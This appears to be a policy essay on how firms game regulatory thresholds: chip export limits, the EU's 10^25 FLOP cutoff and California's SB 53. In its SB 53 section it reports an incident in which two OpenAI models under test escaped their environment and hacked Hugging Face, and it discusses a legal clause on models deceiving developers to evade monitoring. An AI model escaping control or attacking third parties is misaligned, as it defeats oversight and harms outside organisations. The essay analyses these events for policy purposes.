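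The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, also covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 757 H200s. The rule adds linked data centres together, much as bank rules count a whole banking group, so an operator can't get under the threshold by dividing one networked system between several buildings. Even so, the guide, dated the day the rule took effect, suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

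### Which redesigns were gaming

A chip can be close to a limit without having been designed to fit under it. The MI325X is 1% below the 21,000 limit, and the H20 was 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. Nvidia made the H20 after the 2023 rule came out, but AMD had been selling the MI325X for more than a year when the government set the 21,000 limit, so the regulator seems to have fitted that limit to existing products. Anyone who looked only for bunching would count both chips as evidence of avoidance.

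The H800 comes closest to pure gaming. Nvidia lowered the regulated number but kept most of the capability that worried the government, as the Bureau itself found. This was lawful, and Nvidia did not hide it. Nvidia avoided the rule in the same sense that a bank does when it picks an approved modelling method because it gives a lower risk figure.

The H20 is harder to judge. Nvidia's best defence is that the government wanted China to have weaker chips, and the H20 was one. The Bureau had said it did not want to "unduly interfere with commercial trade", and a public limit implies that companies may sell what falls below it. Designing a product to comply with a limit is not always gaming, as when a carmaker fits a cleaner engine to meet an emissions limit.

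Whether the H20 counts as gaming the rule depends on which risk the rule was meant to reduce. If the aim was to make it harder for Chinese companies to train the most advanced models, the rule mostly worked, since buyers would have needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. If the aim was also to limit how well those companies could run such models, the H20 left much of the risk in place. The 2023 rule mentions both the development and the deployment of AI models, but its formulas dealt much better with development.

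The H20 also became more important partly because of drift. Developers began making models more capable by letting them do more computation when answering, which made chips suited to running models more valuable than they had been in 2023. Nvidia chose to give the H20 fast memory but did not cause that change.

Nvidia had a strong financial reason to redesign its chips. It reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025. The H20 brought in $4.6 billion in roughly the ten weeks before the licence requirement of April 2025. Nvidia has not said what the redesign cost, but even $100 million would have been only about two days' sales at that rate. The strategy carried a risk, because a chip made for one country's rules is hard to sell elsewhere. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and orders after the government imposed the licence requirement.

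### What is different about training compute

The EU and California compute thresholds are public numbers, like the chip limits, so a developer can deliberately aim just below one, as Nvidia did with its chips. A count of training operations also leaves out some sources of a model's ability, just as the chip score left out memory.

The chip case is also a reason to be careful with rules that apply only when two conditions are met. A developer could avoid California's full duties by staying under either the compute threshold or the revenue cutoff, although giving up revenue would hurt a developer much more than reducing link speed hurts a chipmaker.

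The two kinds of rule differ most in what a company loses by exceeding the limit. A chip above the export limits could usually not be sold in China at all, while a developer above the EU's threshold can still sell its model in Europe if it carries out the extra duties. In the earlier invented example, avoiding those duties justified trimming a training run by only about 5%. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars of sales, so it made sense to cut the H20's processing score to less than a sixth of the H100's.

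Nvidia could also confine the weaker chip to one market, selling the H20 in China while continuing to sell the H100 elsewhere. A developer, by contrast, normally trains one large model and offers it worldwide. To stay below 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe, it would have to sell a weaker model everywhere, train a second one for Europe, or keep its best model out of Europe.

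## The EU's 10^25 line and what its compute count leaves out

A developer may be able to stay below the EU's cutoff without selling a weaker model, by getting some of the model's ability from computation that the EU doesn't count. The Commission counts much more than the main training run, but it leaves out some large items, including the training of any bigger model that a smaller one learned from. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the cutoff easy to game.

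### How a model comes under the rule

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for *general-purpose* models, those that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Every developer of such a model must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The heavier duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks, apply only to models with "systemic risk".

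The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It can change the cutoff through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

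Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate is above the cutoff, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, which may be months before the model is finished. If it is below, the developer has to keep counting compute for as long as the model is in use, because any further training counts towards the same total, even if the updated model is given a new name.

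The developer can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to the model's safeguards won't help. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time and considers how far it is above the cutoff. As the best models improve, a developer slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP should find it easier to make this case, which gives it less reason to shrink the training run.

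Staying below the cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the heavier duties. If a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP matched the best models available, it would have high-impact capabilities, and on the Commission's reading the heavier duties would apply from that moment. The developer would avoid only the presumption and the duty to notify. In practice, though, the Commission would have to notice the model and establish what it could do.

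Crossing the cutoff adds more duties for a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence than for other developers. Below the cutoff, it can be exempt from most of the documentation duties that apply to other general-purpose models. It loses that exemption if the model has systemic risk, so it takes on the documentation duties and the systemic-risk duties at once.

### The cutoff since the 2026 amendments

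The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, describes the main effects as postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, banning some sexual content and simplifying paperwork for smaller companies. Article 51 of the amended Act still has the 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has therefore been able to back the cutoff with fines for only four months.

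*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to be above the cutoff at the end of 2024, based on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The number is almost certainly much higher now. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and a developer that started at that level and increased its training compute fourfold a year would have been using about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026.

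Such a developer would have to cut its training run by 98% to get under the EU cutoff. On the invented figures from earlier, where each tenfold increase in compute adds $1 billion of value, it would give up almost $1.8 billion to save $20 million. Only smaller developers whose planned runs fall near 10²⁵ FLOP have a reason to consider shrinking them.

### What the Commission counts

The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of specially chosen data. It also includes generating *synthetic data*, which is training material written by another model, if the data is private. The developer has to count even the synthetic data it throws away. If it builds a model from parts of existing ones, it also has to count the computation used to train those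 parts.

The EU counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers involved, so a developer can't lower its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The American chip score, by contrast, multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers.

The developer can leave out the compute used for safety tests and research from which only its staff learned something. It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train the larger model (the "teacher") from which a smaller one (the "student") is distilled.

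Suppose a developer trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them synthetic. The developer selected the synthetic tokens from 4 trillion that a teacher model with 400 billion parameters had generated. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating all 4 trillion took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

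| Item | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing 4 trillion tokens, including the 3 trillion discarded | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, if the data is private |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

The student's official total is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the cutoff, although the whole project took about 4.5 × 10²⁵. If the developer had selected its trillion tokens from a larger pool of 6 trillion, the official total would have been 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission.

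The developer could then have brought the total back down to 6.0 × 10²⁴ by publishing the synthetic data. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the internet. But the exclusion lets a developer lower its count without changing the model, though the developer would have to give its competitors the same data.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that follows them faces little legal risk for now.

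### Training someone else's model further

The Commission applies a different rule when one company modifies another's model. The second company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original had systemic risk, the second company also takes on the heavier duties.

A third can be a great deal of compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company could train that model on another 5 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without becoming responsible for the result. If it had used the same amount to train a new model from scratch, it would have been above the cutoff. (When a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.)

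The rule can also let a model cross the cutoff without anyone having to report it. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later trains it further with another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does the same further training, it doesn't become the model's provider, because it has used only 31% of the original compute. It seems nobody has to notify the Commission in that case. The two companies must really be separate, since work done on the original developer's behalf counts as the developer's own.

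The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. It expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at first, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports first-hand cases of institutions materially changing a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with far less than a third.

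### Four gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that can make a model more capable than you would expect from its training compute. The Commission's guidelines, published later, closed part of the gap they found.

| Technique | Estimated effect | EU treatment now | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A detectable general improvement from about 15% more compute | Counts if the original developer does it; the one-third rule covers others | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
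| Reusing a model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Reused parameters and private synthetic data count; the teacher's training does not | Cut the cutoff to 10²⁴ FLOP for these models, or cover every student whose teacher is above the cutoff |
| Expanding a model | 20% to 76% less compute | Old and new training both count; the saving does not | Cut the cutoff to 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
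| More compute when the model runs | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 100 times more training | Does not count | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

They warn that these estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The four sets of evidence also vary a good deal in quality.

**Fine-tuning.** Pistillo and Villalobos sought a figure to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which uses little compute, from a second round of training labelled as fine-tuning. They took 2% as the smallest reliable reduction in a model's error, and assumed that error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.15. The extra compute required is then 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1, or about 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. The same reduction would take roughly 50% more compute, rather than 15%, if the exponent were about 0.05, as Kaplan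 and colleagues found.

The 15% rule was proposed for an American reporting order, which *Beyond Training* lists as revoked. The EU already counts fine-tuning by the original developer, so the proposal is useful there mainly for comparison with the one-third rule. A company that adds between 15% and 33% of a model's original training compute may make the model generally better without becoming responsible for it.

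Neither percentage is much use against narrow improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one training method that greatly improved results on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A company that fine-tuned a model to write malicious software could do a lot of harm with far less than 15% of that compute.

The tenfold saving from reusing an earlier model is an upper limit. Some of the evidence for it compares model sizes rather than the compute needed for equal performance. TinyBERT, for example, was distilled from (trained to imitate) BERT, an older language model, and is 7.5 times smaller. A direct comparison of performance found that the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. For AI agents that learn by trial and error, reusing an earlier agent reduced compute 10- to 15-fold when the aim was to match it, but only two- to fivefold when the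 aim was to surpass it.

Newer evidence suggests that distillation can be very effective for reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported fine-tuning an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same original model at length by trial and error, it solved 47%. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek used it three times, the fine-tuning would have taken well under 1% as many tokens as the model's original training.

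Either of the proposed fixes would cover many more models. By the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, which Pistillo and Villalobos considered a manageable number. But distillation takes few resources, and they note that a team of six built Orca, a distilled model. A rule that covered every model distilled from a large one would apply to small research groups and to models too weak to be a concern.

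A developer can expand a trained model by adding parameters, then train the larger version in less time than it would take to start again. The guidelines address the most obvious abuse, which is counting the two training runs separately, by requiring the developer to add them together. A developer that spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the small model and 5 × 10²⁴ on the expanded one has used 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the cutoff.

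A model at 10²⁵ FLOP might still perform like one that took 1.25 to 4 times as much compute. Many of the experiments used models such as BERT-Base, which has only about 110 million parameters, so it is uncertain how much compute developers would save on models a thousand times larger.

By the estimates in the table, running a model for longer on each request could make one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In mathematics and coding, where the effect extends further, 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

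For a popular product, avoiding a rule this way soon uses more compute than it saves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses about 10¹¹ operations per request, roughly enough to produce one token. A thousandfold increase makes that 10¹⁴, while a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 10¹². The developer saves nearly 10²⁶ operations in training but uses about 10¹⁴ more for every token, so the saving is gone after a trillion tokens. A service that gave 100 million people 1,000 tokens each per day would reach that total in ten days.

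Running a model for a long time is more practical for someone who needs only a few answers. OpenAI's Astra worked for 29 hours to break into a browser, and an attacker might need to succeed only once. None of that computation would count as training, which leaves a serious gap in what the cutoff measures, even if few developers would use it to get a commercial product under the line.

### Does less compute mean less risk?

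Heim and Koessler claim that a model trained with less compute is less capable, and so less risky, but only for "a given model architecture and training algorithm". In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that compute thresholds miss many of the techniques that improve models most, because those techniques add nothing to training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, wrote that the EU's cutoff "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous.

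Hooker's objection would hold even if no developer tried to avoid the rule. Heim and Koessler largely accept the facts behind it, which is one reason they would use compute only as a first filter. Their argument about capability is meant instead to answer Wachter's objection, which is about gaming.

Their argument holds for improvements that help every model equally, since the smaller run still produces the weaker model. But such improvements weaken the cutoff over time, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If they halved the compute needed for any given ability every year, after four years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had once taken 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

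The argument fails when a developer can replace computation that counts with computation that doesn't. Distillation is the clearest case. A small model gains a lot from a larger teacher, though a developer's largest model has no larger teacher to learn from. Because of the law, a developer that would otherwise train directly with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might choose a distilled model at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would halve the count but might not lower the risk.

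The more compute distillation actually saves, the further it extends the temptation to stay below the cutoff. In the earlier example, only developers planning runs up to about 5% above the cutoff would gain by shrinking them. If distillation cost nothing extra and reduced compute 2.5-fold, that range would extend to about 2.6 times the cutoff. The developer that had planned to use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still do better to comply, since it would need at least a 3.4-fold saving. With a tenfold saving, it would gain by staying below the cutoff.

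However, the developer usually has to pay for the teacher. Training one with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $25 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler use, more than the $20 million the developer hoped to save. A developer that already has a teacher avoids this expense. But if it sells the teacher in Europe, it already has the heavier duties for that model and could probably reuse much of the work for the student.

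The incentive is therefore strongest for a developer that keeps its teacher model in-house or can use someone else's. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the in-house approach would depend on how well regulators check for unreleased models. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product, but its examples don't settle whether teaching another model is such a process.

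A company may also try to escape the duties by changing its legal role or the stated purpose of its model, or by keeping a product out of Europe.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but don't identify any provider that has stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP because of the law. They and Wachter wrote before the duties applied, so they could only predict how providers would respond.

A capable model below the cutoff is weak evidence of gaming. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU cutoff. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading commercial models of the time. But V3 came out about seven months before the EU's duties began, and American export limits had already given Chinese developers a strong reason to use less compute, so DeepSeek would probably have built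 the same model without the EU cutoff.

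## California's 10^26 line and the incidents of 2026

California's compute cutoff is ten times as high as the EU's, and two events in 2026 raised doubts about it. OpenAI did not have to report a break-in by its own models, mainly because of how the law defines harm. Anthropic disclosed that some of its most capable models had used less compute than the cutoff. That looks like drift, although the company hasn't published enough figures to rule out gaming.

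### Duties tied to the company and to the model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material changes the developer makes. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

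| Duty | Which developers | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large | Frontier models |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | Each new frontier model they release |
| Publish summaries of the model's risk assessments | Large | Each new frontier model they release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Large | Frontier models |
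| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Let safety staff report catastrophic risks without retaliation | All frontier developers | Any general-purpose model |

Suppose a large developer has trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 8 × 10²⁵. It needs a safety framework because of the larger model, but it doesn't have to publish a report on the smaller one. If the smaller model causes an accident, the law encourages but doesn't require the developer to report it. Only the employee protections cover both models, so a safety employee could still warn the state's Attorney General about a catastrophic risk from the smaller one.

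The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but these fines do not apply to smaller frontier developers. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue would count as small.

A firm doesn't need to game a cutoff if it can get it moved before the law passes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents by raising the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute cutoff. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Congress had likewise raised the cutoff for the debit-card fee cap before passing it.

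New York and Illinois have followed California's model, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). All three states' laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

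### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

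SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What happens | What else the law requires |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
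| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The model does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

OpenAI lost control of its models for a time, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That rules out the first three kinds of incident, however much compute it took to train the models.

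The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm. It could have covered the break-in if the models had deceived OpenAI to escape and their conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also applies only to frontier models, so the compute threshold could have mattered here. The state's conclusion implies that at least one of these conditions was not met.

凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, paraphrases Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that reliance on the 10²⁶ figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's two models were below the cutoff, because he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. Leading developers generally keep those figures secret, so outsiders can't check.

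The definition of harm was therefore enough to exclude the break-in, unless the deception clause applied. Whether the compute cutoff also excluded it is unknown. Lowering the cutoff to 10²⁵ FLOP would not by itself make developers report a similar break-in if the model only exploited a security flaw to get out and no one was hurt.

OpenAI's proposal also focuses on harm. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. That standard requires no injury or minimum amount of damage, so it fits the Hugging Face case well. But it would cover only "frontier models", so a break-in by a model below the compute cutoff could still go unreported.

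The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier bill that he vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ FLOP cutoff, but it would have required developers to report events that increased the risk of serious harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition.

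### California's response

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the same order, he convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's main recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and new powers for the state to set standards and stop dangerous systems. It lists none that would change the 10²⁶ cutoff, but it does say the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If the legislature took that literally, the compute cutoff would no longer decide which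 companies had to meet the baseline, though it could still decide which had to do more.

Singer and colleagues likewise say that California needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents. They treat which companies to cover as one of the main choices in implementing the law.

### Claude models below the cutoff

McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some had taken considerably less. These totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a later clarification by McCandlish (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

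McCandlish's reason was that much of Claude's recent improvement came from more efficient training methods rather than more compute, and that abilities may improve even faster as AI does more of the research into those methods.

Anthropic did not publish a figure for any single model. "Most" also allows for some models above the cutoff, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, thinks the Mythos and Fable models could be among them. Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now thinks several of them were probably below 10²⁶. An outsider relying on estimates like these could not have told whether a model was above California's cutoff.

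Anthropic earns far more than $500 million a year, so it is a large frontier developer if it has started training any model above the cutoff. But SB 53 would not require it to publish risk assessments for the Claude models below the cutoff, or to report incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes detailed assessments of its major models anyway, but a less forthcoming company with the same models could lawfully publish nothing about them.

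### Signs of gaming

Calling this drift assumes that Anthropic would have trained the same models without SB 53. Outsiders can't check that assumption, but gaming should leave some evidence.

If Anthropic had planned its models around the law, they should cluster just below 10²⁶ FLOP, because going much lower would sacrifice capability for no legal benefit. Nvidia's H20 chip, for example, was 1.3% below the limit it was designed to meet. McCandlish described some Claude models as well below the cutoff, which is evidence against gaming, but only compute figures for each model could show whether others were at, say, 9.9 × 10²⁵.

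A second sign would be a change in Anthropic's training around the time of the law. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. If Anthropic was responding to it, models planned before mid-2025 should have used more compute than later ones, or compute should have abruptly stopped growing. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this. However, it told the researcher Ethan Mollick in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its leading model, did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, so Anthropic was already building leading models below this level before SB 53 became law. The comparison is imperfect because a federal reporting order, since revoked, had used the same figure from October 2023.

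Internal documents would be the best evidence, but none is public. The law's employee protections may not bring any to light, because they cover staff who report a catastrophic risk or a violation. A memo recommending a slightly smaller training run to stay under the cutoff need not describe either.

A developer could also try to split a large training run into smaller ones. SB 53 makes this difficult by counting the original run and the developer's later training together. A company that spent 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a first run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would have a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the 10²⁶ threshold. McCandlish's figures include later training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold just by leaving it out.

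Splitting the work between two unrelated companies might succeed. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. The model's total is above the cutoff, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. On a literal reading, neither company has. A court might read the law differently, and there is no sign that Anthropic has divided its training in this way. (The law also doesn't mention the compute that trained a larger "teacher" model, which the EU's count leaves out.)

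Anthropic would also have gained very little by gaming the cutoff. A developer that cared only about money would not spend more on compliance than it would otherwise pay in fines. If it expected fines for ten violations at the maximum rate, staying under the cutoff would save it at most $10 million. On the invented figures used earlier, that saving would justify shrinking a run only if it was planned at no more than about 2.3% above the cutoff. A company that already has one frontier model would save even less, because it would still need a framework and the staff to run it.

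By contrast, training efficiently saves a lot of money with or without a law. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million, so a method that halved the compute needed for such a model would save about $35 million on one run. Anthropic had also been urging legislators since June to lower the cutoff, which would be odd if it had worked to stay below it. The evidence is incomplete, but drift explains it much better than gaming does.

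### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which counts as small under SB 53. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense, because dangerous models may take less and less compute to train.

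Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill represents the June proposals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

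Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use. The rules would therefore burden smaller firms whose models are less capable, while richer companies could absorb the cost and gain an advantage.

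Banking gives this argument some support, since much of the cost of compliance is fixed and weighs more heavily on small banks. But the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework address much of this concern. A startup with $50 million of revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. Sacks did say "eventually", though, and growth and inflation could carry more firms past fixed dollar amounts, as they did with American banks.

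McCandlish's disclosure four days later also weakened the comparison with leading models. If some frontier Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed cutoff, rather than a hundred times. Other companies' best models may well use 10²⁷ FLOP.

The two sides partly disagree about what a cutoff is for. If it is meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger, it should fall as training gets more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in late 2023, when the federal order introduced that figure, would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in late 2026. Anthropic's proposal would then roughly restore the original standard. If the cutoff is meant to catch only the most advanced current models, 10²⁵ may be too low, since it would also cover models well behind the best ones.

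SB 53 reflects the second view: it directs the state to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Even by that standard, 10²⁶ FLOP now looks too high, though the disclosure doesn't establish that 10²⁵ should replace it.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic can spread compliance costs over a very large business, and a lower cutoff would impose new costs on some competitors. McCandlish argues that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient training means more Claude models would come under the rules. More of its models may be covered, but the added cost would be small for a company that already assesses them and faces the EU's cutoff at the same level. The disclosure also advertised Anthropic's efficiency while the company was preparing to sell shares.

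Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft bill as a whole reflects the company's business interests. The bill would override California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws, and it keeps thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage for the government's power to block a model. A company can therefore support rules that cover more models but keep the government's power over each one narrow.

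Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, and rules that raised startups' costs could reduce the value of its investments. Neither he nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of where the cutoff should be, though their interests don't make his objection or its compute figures wrong.

Limits could be based on prediction error, or loss, instead of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A loss limit would adjust automatically for some gains in training efficiency, which let developers reach the same loss with less compute. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss from a model's first stage of training does not depend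 on the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while adding ability in the second stage. California's threshold, despite its faults, counts the compute used in both stages.

The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that outsiders can verify little when developers keep their totals secret. The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish's statement. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the cutoff.

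## Activity that moves outside the rules

A firm can move an activity outside the rules instead of changing how a regulator measures it. Banks did this on a large scale before 2008, and much of the risk came back to them. AI developers could do something similar in several ways. Some AI work already happens outside the rules, but there is little evidence that safety rules are the reason.

### Conduits before 2008

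In the years before the financial crisis, large banks kept hundreds of billions of dollars of loans and securities in *conduits*, companies that existed only to hold them. A typical conduit worked like this:

1. A bank, called the sponsor, set up the conduit, which bought mortgages, company loans and similar assets that would take three to five years to repay.
2. The conduit raised the money by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The main buyers were money market funds, which want very safe investments.
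3. When the paper fell due, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old.
4. The bank promised to pay the investors if the conduit could not find new buyers. In return, it took a fee or the conduit's profits.

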